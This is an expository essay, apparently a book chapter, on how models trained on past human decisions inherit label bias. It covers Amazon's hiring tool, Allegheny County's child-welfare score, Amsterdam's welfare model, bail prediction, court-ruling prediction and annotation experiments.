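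In 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. It trained the models on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

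Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but its staff couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that recruiters saw the rankings but never relied on them alone. There is good evidence that the model was biased, but no evidence of how many women, if any, missed out on a job because of it.

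The usual explanation is that Amazon had favoured men and the models copied this. Dastin gives more weight to a different cause, that most of the CVs came from men. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. If the label is "hired", the word "women's" does not help a model predict who was hired, however few women apply. A penalty would appear only if women were hired less often than men whose CVs matched theirs on the other features the model used.

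The models may instead have treated past applicants as examples of good candidates, since the plan was to search the web for people worth recruiting. A model that rates strangers by their resemblance to a 90% male pool will favour men even if every past hiring decision was fair. The fault would then lie in using "applied to Amazon" as a proxy label for "worth hiring".

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, offer a rival explanation, in which the labels could be entirely fair. They measure a model's bias by rewriting each application to look as if it came from a man, then from a woman, and taking the average difference between the two scores. For a simple model that adds up weighted features, they show that

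bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + …

where s is how much a feature changes on average between the female and male versions, and α is the weight that the model gives it. A model is therefore biased whenever the features that change with gender help on balance to predict the label. They can help simply because the model lacks something relevant to the job that differs between men and women.

In an invented example, half of the male applicants and a quarter of the female ones have a useful skill that the software can't detect. Managers hire 20% of the people with the skill and 4% of those without it, regardless of sex, so they hire 12% of the men and 8% of the women. If every woman's CV contains "women's" and no man's does, a model trained on these decisions will learn to subtract four percentage points for that word. In the formula, s is −1 because the word disappears from the male version, α is −4 points,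 and the bias is 4 points in favour of men. The model predicts 8% for a woman with the skill and 12% for a man with it, although each had a 20% chance of being hired.

Amazon needed different or corrected labels if its managers were prejudiced, and additional features if the model was missing relevant ones. Deleting the word "women's" would fix neither problem. To tell which explanation was right, Amazon would have had to compare men and women who were equal on everything that mattered for the job, including whatever the software had missed. Isley and colleagues say the two problems are often indistinguishable in practice. They also suggest that missing features explain why a model they trained on real admissions scores from a master's programme slightly favoured women.

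Some details in Dastin's report fit the rival explanation. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various programming languages. They often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and the results seemed almost random. The tool evidently missed much of what makes someone good at a job. Amazon's managers may still have been prejudiced, since prejudiced labels and poor features can easily occur together, but the case is much weaker evidence of inheritance than St George's.

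### Allegheny County: predicting an official decision

Child protection officials often cannot observe what they most want to know. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. When somebody calls the county's hotline, the tool combines official records about the family into a risk score from 1 to 20. A screener sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator.

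The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. (The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the developers later dropped that target.) This label records a decision by caseworkers and judges, which stands in for serious harm. It misses harm that officials never learn about, and it may include children who were removed because an official mistook poverty for neglect. The label also depends on whether anyone investigates the family, which is the decision the tool is supposed to inform, since the authorities are unlikely to remove a child without an investigation.

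*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9% with the screeners deciding, and would have been 20% with the score alone. The county objected that the score-only scenario was hypothetical, because the tool never makes the decision by itself.

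That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the tool harmed families, and the comparison gives screeners credit for overruling it. But finding out what a model has learned from its labels requires looking at its scores before anyone corrects them. Even then, a gap in scores doesn't show what caused it, because the labels record only removals. Black children in the county might have been at greater risk on average, for instance because of poverty, or officials might have been quicker to remove them at the same level of risk.

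The developers looked for evidence outside the child protection system. In a 2020 study, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the scores to hospital records and found that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries. Doctors treating an injury don't know the score, and the injury doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the parents, so it is unlikely that the tool merely predicts officials' prejudices. The finding is weaker evidence that the tool is fair, because a score can track injuries well overall and still be too high for one group. Testing for that would require comparing children from different groups who had the same score.

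Other critics have focused on disability. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported that federal civil rights lawyers were examining the tool after concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities. The local radio station WESA (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints in autumn 2022 and that, according to two sources, Justice Department lawyers had urged them to. The lawyers were worried that the algorithm could "harden bias" against people with disabilities, including families with mental health problems.

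Youth Today reported on the Hackneys, a couple whose daughter was taken into care at eight months old after she arrived at hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The parents and their lawyer believe that the tool may have flagged the couple because of their disabilities. This is hard for a family to establish, because the child's condition might have prompted an investigation whatever the score was, and parents who don't know the score can't check what part it played in a decision.

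If past caseworkers removed children from disabled parents too readily, a model that uses disability-related records will learn to treat those records as signs of danger. But if disabled parents more often need help they don't get, the same records may predict real neglect. The county has leaned towards the second view, saying that parents with disabilities may need additional support. That would be a good argument for using the score to offer services, but it is less convincing when a high score leads to an investigation, which can end with the family losing the child.

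The complaints and the federal lawyers' interest were not findings of discrimination. The county was still using the tool when the Associated Press reported on them in January 2023.

### Amsterdam: a correction that didn't last

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before it affected anyone. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted the model to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that staff could investigate fewer people and find more problems. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out sex, nationality and age.

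The system was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Each label recorded whether the case had turned out to be worth investigating, which is partly an outcome and partly a judgement. An undeclared bank account found by an investigator is a fact, much like contraband found in a pedestrian's pocket. But city staff also decided whom to investigate, how hard to look, and whether a discrepancy was serious enough to count.

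In the city's tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, where "wrongly" means only that the flag disagreed with the old investigators' conclusion. Investigators may have searched migrants' affairs more thoroughly or judged their mistakes more harshly. Some of the features may also have worked less well for migrants, as in Isley and colleagues' explanation of the Amazon case. If officials had investigated migrants on weaker suspicion, the bias could instead have reversed, as with the police searches, and the model would have underestimated migrants' risk.

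The developers tried to fix the problem by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. In the developers' tests, this reduced the difference between the groups, and the city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the city's caseworkers did, without finding more problems. Smart Check therefore failed on fairness and did not deliver the fewer, better-targeted investigations the city had wanted. Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023.

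Reweighting balances a model's errors for the people in the old data, but not necessarily for new applicants, who may differ from the people whom officials had chosen to investigate. In a short pilot, chance can also move the error rates of small groups a good deal. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the developers overcorrected a prejudice. But by checking the model again in a pilot, the city did learn that a model can pass a fairness test on past decisions and fail the same kind of test a few months later.

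### From single cases to general claims

The St George's case shows that programs do inherit prejudice from past decisions in practice. The commission knew the program's target, could read its weights, and had its author's explanation for choosing them. In the other three cases, the model or its scores showed a disparity, but prejudice in the labels is only one possible cause.

We can't judge from these cases how common inheritance is, because of how they came to light. A lecturer happened to walk past an open door, Amazon's staff talked to a reporter, and two local governments were unusually willing to let outsiders study their models. Such a list would omit organisations whose models copied their prejudices without anyone noticing, and organisations whose models turned out fair.

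A survey of many systems would help, but it has to record results for each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million job applications to 150 employers that all used one vendor's screening software. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American employment law that flags a job if the software recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where their group fell below this line. When the researchers pooled all the jobs, the disparity disappeared, because high recommendation rates for some jobs offset low ones for others.

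This is far better evidence of how widespread unequal results are than any single scandal. But recommendation rates alone can't show that the software learned the inequality from earlier hiring decisions. Researchers would also need to know what labels the vendor used and compare the disparities in those labels with the ones in the recommendations. Lawsuits over hiring software have the same problem, because evidence that a tool rejects one group more often doesn't show what its makers trained it on.

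It is also unclear what a better label would have changed. The figure of 60 lost interviews at St George's is based on the effect of the sex and race penalties. An unprejudiced panel might also have read the school reports and personal statements differently, so the figure doesn't show whom that panel would have chosen. Selective labels prevent an answer for St George's, Amazon and Amsterdam. In Allegheny County, hospital data provide part of the answer, for the kinds of harm that bring a child to a hospital.

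## Archive studies: bail decisions, court rulings and models of human judges

Like the developers who checked Allegheny County's scores against hospital records, researchers who study archives compare judgements with what happened later. They fit a model to a large collection of past judgements, then test whether the model or the people predicted the outcomes more accurately. The oldest of these studies make the best case for learning from recorded decisions, because they found that a crude model of an expert's judgements often predicts better than the expert does.

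### A model that beats the person it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologists' ratings and those produced by the weights against the diagnoses.

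The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. Psychologists call this technique judgemental bootstrapping.

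It works because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives it the same rating. Goldberg makes this precise with two equations:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C measures whether the judge also detects a real pattern that no weighted sum captures, such as an informative combination of scores.

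For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, multiplying by Rₛ lowers this to 0.24, and the term with C adds about 0.05. The psychologists therefore lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained by seeing things that the formula missed.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This fits the explanation, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The diagnoses are an imperfect standard, because Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient groups as uncontaminated, apparently meaning that the questionnaire had not influenced the diagnosis. The typical model was more accurate than the typical psychologist in two of those three groups, but less accurate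 in the largest.

Dawes studied decisions that people had made as part of their jobs, whereas Goldberg's psychologists made their ratings for research. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes his 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon's psychology department. The study compared the admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the faculty's opinion of the same people as students some years later. The correlation was only 0.19 for the committee's own ratings and 0.25 for a model of the committee. The 0.19 figure comes from just 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years.

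Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then asked how much of the models' success came from the way the experts weighed the evidence. They built thousands of models with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each feature counted, so that better grades always helped an applicant. They also tried giving every feature the same weight.

| Who judged what | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
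|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists: psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students: other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students: the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon admissions committee: later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights always did better. This greatly weakens the case for learning from past decisions, because in these studies the records of what experts decided added nothing beyond a list of relevant features and the direction in which each one counts. Dawes does credit experts with knowing which features to list, though.

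He knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. But the financial ratios in the data had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly.

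### Why consistent bias survives

Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will share it too. The reason is easiest to see by writing a committee member's rating of an applicant as

rating = weighted features − b × group + error,

where group is 1 for applicants the committee dislikes and 0 for everyone else. Fitting a model to many ratings averages out the error but recovers the penalty b along with the legitimate weights, even if surnames have to stand in for the group, as at St George's.

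Removing the random error can increase the penalty's effect on who gets in, even though the penalty stays the same size. Suppose the committee takes half a point off one of two equally good applicants, and its random errors have a standard deviation of one point. The penalised applicant will still come out ahead about 36% of the time. A model of the committee applies the same penalty without the random errors, so that applicant always loses.

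Comparing a model's predictions with later outcomes might not reveal a prejudice it copied from human judges. In Dawes's admissions study, the outcome was the opinion of faculty in the same department as the admissions committee. If the faculty and the committee had shared a prejudice, a model that copied it would have looked more accurate. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguishes models fitted to judges' predictions from models fitted to outcomes. Models fitted to outcomes avoid copying the judges only if someone other than the judges determines those outcomes.

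### Bail decisions in New York

Bail decisions come closer to meeting this condition. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the city's judges as releasing or detaining defendants based on whether they expect the defendants to fail to appear in court. The court's record of whether a defendant appeared doesn't depend on what the judge thought of the defendant.

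In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model using records of about 760,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The label was whether a released defendant missed a court date, not whether the judge had released them. The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

Nobody knows whether the detained defendants would have turned up in court, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others.

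Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of the 90 miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of every 100, and 10 of them miss court. Random assignment makes the two sets of defendants alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers let the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as detained, leaving 80 free. If 5 of those 10 missed court, only 7 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 10 of the 80 released by the strict judge. Adding the model's choices to the lenient judge's would therefore lead to fewer missed court appearances with the same number of people released. This comparison doesn't require guessing whether detained people would have missed court, because the lenient judge released everyone the model chose from.

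This method can't show what would happen if the model freed people whom even lenient judges jail. The study's main simulation ranks all defendants by predicted risk and frees some of these people, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved. The simulated rule could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The paper's summary calls the first result a reduction in "crime", which in this simulation means failure to appear.

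Kleinberg and colleagues report that such gains are possible while also reducing racial disparities in the number of people jailed. This finding does not show whether the model predicts risk equally well for every group.

The researchers also applied Goldberg's method to the judges by training a second model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant. At the same release rate, following this model led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' real decisions did. Unlike the model, the judges had seen the defendants and heard the lawyers. If that extra information had improved their decisions on average, the model's results should have been worse than theirs. The judges' departures from their usual practice seem instead to have been mostly noise.

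But the model of the judges did worse than the model trained on court attendance. Inconsistency can't explain the difference, because both models are consistent. The judges as a group apparently gave some recorded facts the wrong weight, and the model trained on their decisions learned to do the same. Anyone who had trained only on the judges' decisions would have seen an improvement without knowing that a larger one was possible.

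### What judges might want besides attendance

A judge who releases a defendant likely to miss court isn't necessarily making a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have aims their model ignores, such as preventing violent crime or reducing racial inequality. They found that their rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime. That answers part of the objection, but judges may also have aims that the data don't record. If a judge frees a mother because nobody else can look after her children, and she then misses her hearing, the simulation counts her release as an error even though the judge may have foreseen that risk and accepted it.

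One way to account for such aims is to look for decisions that they couldn't explain. In later work on New York's bail judges, Rambachan tested whether each judge's pattern of releases was compatible with accurate predictions, allowing for a range of possible aims and for information missing from the records. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This supports a narrower claim than the simulation might suggest, because although the other judges may also be making mistakes, their decisions could still reflect aims that the model ignored.

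The outcome is also a proxy label. A missed court date counts the same whether the defendant fled or mixed up the time, although a reminder might have prevented the second case. A judge who disagrees with the model may therefore be predicting something closer to what matters legally.

### Predicting rulings from the court's own words

A tribunal's ruling settles whether an employer dismissed someone unfairly. There is no separate outcome to check the ruling against, as there is with court attendance in bail cases, so researchers who try to predict rulings use the rulings themselves as labels.

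In the best-known early attempt, from 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Their program used words and phrases from the court's published judgments, with the verdicts removed. It was right in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the court's description of the facts was especially informative.

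Masha Medvedeva and other researchers objected that the court had written this description after the hearing, knowing how it would rule. In an invented case, a shop worker says her manager sacked her for asking about holiday pay, and the manager says she was always late. Before the hearing, these are two allegations. A tribunal that believes the worker might write that she "was punctual on most days" and that the employer "kept no record of lateness". If a model is given this text as "the facts", its input already reveals whom the tribunal believed. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) likewise notes that judges usually settle the legal facts only when they reach a judgment, so nobody could use those facts to forecast it.

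Medvedeva and colleagues tested the objection in 2021 by replacing the human rights court's judgments with documents written before the ruling. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues report in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) that predictions got worse. They add that this may not be entirely due to removing hints, because the earlier documents may also lack legitimate information that came out later.

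*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Many of these papers based their predictions on the text of the final judgment. *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, also prompts a language model to identify the ruling from the court's own final statements and then give a "prediction" of whether the appeal succeeded. Classifying old cases this way can be useful to legal researchers, but it doesn't forecast court decisions.

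Watson and colleagues measured how much such hints help. They collected 13,253 judgments from the UK's employment tribunals, covering 33,158 claims, and trained models to predict whether each claim succeeded. The models saw only a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the result. Two legal experts checked a test set of 1,128 claims, and at least one of them still found a hint of the outcome in about a quarter. The models did better on those claims.

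The researchers then had a language model check the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their simpler models used. It flagged 200 that might reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". A model trained only on these 200 phrases beat law doctoral students who had read the same summaries. But removing the phrases and training a model on everything else barely lowered the score.

Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers check them for such hints, because the text still contains information useful to the models without the flagged phrases. That may be right, but some of this information could be hints that the flagging missed. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time and a doctoral candidate's 67% of the time, while the two humans agreed on 73%. Deleting phrases also can't undo the tribunal's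 choice of which facts to mention. "Punctual on most days" contains no legal wording that reveals the outcome, but a tribunal that had ruled for the employer might have left it out.

### Whose ruling counts

Developers must also choose which court's ruling to use as the label. Most cases at the European Court of Human Rights end with a judgment by a seven-judge Chamber, but a few go to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which can disagree with the Chamber. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, treat the Grand Chamber's ruling as the correct label, so on this view nobody knows the correct label for a case that never reached the Grand Chamber.

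They tried nine ways of dealing with 5,902 Chamber cases on the right to a fair trial. These included treating the Chamber's ruling as correct, discarding the case, copying the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case, and counting a violation if even one judge had voted for it. Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can check. For example, discarding the Chamber cases is safe only if the cases that reach the Grand Chamber are typical of the rest, which is unlikely.

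The choice of training rulings changed what the models could predict. Steging and Zbiegień scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Models trained on the Chamber's rulings scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on later Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings scored 0 on the Chamber cases and 19 on the Grand Chamber cases. The second pair of scores is uncertain because the Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases and results varied a lot between training runs. All the scores are low, even though the models used descriptions of the facts that the court had written after ruling.

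### Forecasting a court and advising one

The recorded ruling is the right label for a tool that forecasts a court's decisions. A worker deciding whether to accept a settlement wants to know how the tribunal will rule, including the effect of any prejudice it has. A forecast that corrected for the prejudice would mislead her about her chances. The labels should come from the court that will hear her case, and the inputs should be documents that exist before the hearing, such as the claim form and the employer's reply. Watson and colleagues note that researchers can rarely get these documents, which is why so many studies use judgments instead.

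A tool that advises a court needs a label for what the judge is trying to get right. Bail decisions are partly predictions, so an outcome such as court attendance is a better label than the judge's past decision, provided that someone has dealt with the missing outcomes and the judge remains free to weigh other aims. Unfair dismissal cases have no such outcome. A model trained on past rulings can show a judge only what colleagues usually decide, which may help courts treat similar cases alike.

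The timing of the inputs matters less for such a tool. A judge who has settled the facts and only needs help applying the law can reasonably give them to a model, as long as they were written down before the decision. Court clerks consulted for *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) estimated that, outside criminal law, writing up the facts takes about 10% of the time spent drafting a decision and the legal reasoning takes 85%. A tool that also needed the reasoning as input could therefore be used only after nearly all the drafting was done.

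High accuracy can be a bad sign in a model meant to advise judges. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* discusses about half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges, and suggests measuring how well one can predict a ruling before the judge has heard the case. If the prediction is very good, the hearing may have made little difference. Early predictions can also be accurate because some relevant facts, such as conditions in the applicant's country, are public beforehand. But to the extent that a model succeeds because a judge turns nearly everyone down, its predictions are useless as advice to the judge, though the applicant's lawyer can still use them.

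Advice also changes the records that later models learn from. Albright (2024) studied bail courts where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 50% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. A developer who later trains a model on these decisions would partly be training it on the algorithm's recommendations, much as models train on machine-made labels in Taori and Hashimoto's feedback loop.

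### What the archives leave out

The New York records don't describe how a defendant behaved in court or what their lawyer said. Kleinberg and colleagues could still work out that such things did not help judges predict attendance on average, because they could check the decisions against whether released defendants came back to court. A ruling on unfair dismissal has no such outcome to check against. If a model and a tribunal disagree, a researcher can't tell from the file whether the tribunal was inconsistent or noticed that a witness was lying.

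Archives also contain only the verdicts that people gave under their actual working conditions. Random assignment lets researchers compare strict judges with lenient ones, but all of them had the same crowded schedule. Averaging many judges, as Goldberg did with his psychologists, would not remove a mistake that haste leads most of them to make. Comparing these cases with ones that got more time would not help much either. Courts tend to give longer hearings to harder and more serious cases, so the comparison would mix the effect of the extra time with differences between the cases.

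## Controlled experiments: asking about facts and asking about violations

In an experiment, the researcher decides who answers which question about which case, and so can separate influences that are mixed together in an archive. In one such experiment, Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four simple rules and gathered 2,000 pictures or comments for each. They asked some people whether an item had certain features, and others whether the same item broke the rule. Each rule depended only on whether those features were present, so both questions should logically have led to the same verdicts, but people found fewer violations when asked about the rule.

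### Four codes and three ways of asking

| Code | An item breaks the rule if any of these is present |
|---|---|
| Clothing (a school or office dress code) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal (a school food policy) | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet (a code for dogs in a block of flats) | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
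| Comment (guidelines for an online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers chose features from real codes that an ordinary person could judge from the item alone. For instance, they left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. Some features still leave room for opinion, such as whether a dog counts as large.

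The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Twenty people labelled each item under each condition, and nobody could label the same set under two conditions. The researchers filled the conditions in consecutive batches instead of randomly assigning each person, so the groups might have differed from the start. The gap remained when they accounted for age and gender, though they had this information for only some participants.

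In an invented example, a photograph from the meal set shows a chicken wrap with a small heap of chips and a spoonful of coleslaw. Twenty people in the factual condition say whether the meal has high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. They don't know that any school has a policy. One says yes to the sugar, six to the fried food and nine to the shortage of fruit and vegetables. Some say yes twice, so twelve people say yes to at least one question. The if-then rule counts each of the twelve as finding a violation, so the meal's factual label is 12/20, or 0.60.

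Another twenty people read the school's policy and say whether the meal violates it. If eight say it does, the label is 0.40. Each of the twenty then marks which of the same three features justify their answer.

The last twenty people get the factual questions too, but are told that the aim is to evaluate whether meals are "healthy and wholesome". This condition tests whether people who give verdicts are more lenient only because they know the setting. Suppose eleven of these twenty say yes to at least one feature, which gives a label of 0.55. A developer who follows the majority would then ban the meal based on either set of factual answers, but allow it based on the verdicts people gave.

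### The size of the gap

The real averages were close to those in this example. Factual labels produced more violations than elicited verdicts in all four sets. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

The paper also gives the average difference per item regardless of direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. This measure is less useful because chance inflates it. If a fifth of people would condemn an item, two random groups of twenty will differ by about 10 points on average even when both answer the same question. The first set of averages takes direction into account, so chance differences cancel out.

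The researchers also tested each item separately. The two conditions differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other sets in between. The figure for comments means little, since such a test can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference. But with twenty people per condition, the test can detect only a large difference on a single item. A split of 10 against 3 is significant, but the invented meal's 12 against 8 is not. The evidence for a gap in the comments is therefore a small shift across the whole set.

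The researchers called an item contentious if at least 20% of its factual labels disagreed with the rest. Among contentious meals, 63% got significantly different labels in the two conditions.

They had also picked items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so the averages describe how people treat doubtful cases. The lunches a school actually serves would include many that nobody would question, so the average gap would probably be smaller.

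### Explaining the gap

Some of the gap could be plain arithmetic. Suppose a meal has none of the three features, but people carelessly answer "yes" to any question 5% of the time. Someone who answers three factual questions has a 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, chance of at least one mistaken "yes", which the rule turns into a violation. Someone who answers one question about the policy makes the mistake 5% of the time. That is a gap of nine points, although nobody has been lenient. With an error rate of 10%, the figures are 27% and 10%. (The effect almost disappears for meals that really do break the rule, so the average over a whole set would be smaller.)

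Genuine uncertainty can work in the same way. At most nine of the twenty people thought the invented meal had any given feature, but twelve counted as having found a violation because different people picked different features. People asked whether the meal violates the policy may instead form one overall impression.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the two groups would have given the same answers about each individual feature, but participants in the verdict condition reported 11 of the 12 features less often than participants in the factual condition.

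That result doesn't prove that the two groups saw the food differently, because the verdict group reported features as reasons for a verdict they had just given. Someone who had let the meal pass would have looked inconsistent if they then called the chips a significant amount of fried food, and someone who had condemned it for the chips might not have bothered to report the coleslaw. Earlier research by Holyoak and others found that people adjust their view of the evidence to fit the verdict they favour. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results, because the earlier studies involved long, ambiguous cases and theirs involved a glance at a picture.

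They checked several other explanations:

- **Context.** Factual answers given with context still differed significantly from elicited verdicts. For meals and dogs, context made no significant difference to the factual answers at all. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.
- **Wording.** Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference to the verdicts.
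- **Order.** Nor did it matter significantly whether people gave their verdict before or after they assessed the features.

The last two checks used only a sample of the items, so they might have missed a small effect. The wording check also covered only the verdict questions. Some people tend to answer "yes" to any survey question, and in the factual condition they had three chances to do so.

The layout of the form is another possible cause. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. The versions used identical definitions and differed only in how the screens were arranged. Depending on the version, annotators marked 26.8% to 33.5% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% to 59.0% as offensive language. Both low figures came from the version that put all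 the options on a single screen. Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

These differences are about as large as Balagopalan and colleagues' gaps for clothing and comments. Their two forms also differed in layout, because the verdict form had an extra question and took longer to complete. Layout may therefore account for part of the smaller gaps, but it is less likely to explain gaps of 15 to 20 points.

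### The cost of condemning wrongly

Balagopalan and colleagues' own suggestion is that people hesitate to find a violation because a mistaken one may harm somebody. In decision theory, this amounts to a higher threshold. Let A be the cost of wrongly condemning an item and B the cost of wrongly letting it pass. A person who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should answer "violation" only if they think the chance of one is above

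A / (A + B).

If wrongly condemning someone is as bad as wrongly excusing them, the threshold for condemning is one half. If it is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two-thirds. Someone who is 60% sure that the chips amount to "a significant amount of fried food" will then say yes to the factual question and no to the question about the policy. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. Taken literally, this sets the threshold at 10/11. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* notes that theorists have put the criminal standard of proof at about 0.90.

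The suggestion fits two of the findings. A higher threshold would change answers about doubtful items but not clear ones, and the answers about meals showed this pattern. It would also make people less ready to report each feature once they knew what would follow from it. But in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Balagopalan says "we didn't explicitly test why this happens".

One way to test this would be to tell some participants that a violation leads to a reminder and others that it leads to eviction. Research on juries gives some reason to expect an effect. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) asked people how likely guilt would have to be before they would convict. The median juror wanted 9.5 chances in 10 for murder and 7.5 for petty larceny. The difference was much smaller for judges, who wanted 9.2 and 8.7. These figures are stated thresholds, not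 observed verdicts. The review *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reports that mock jurors found for plaintiffs less often under stricter standards when the instructions gave the standard as a probability, but that purely verbal definitions didn't have the intended effect.

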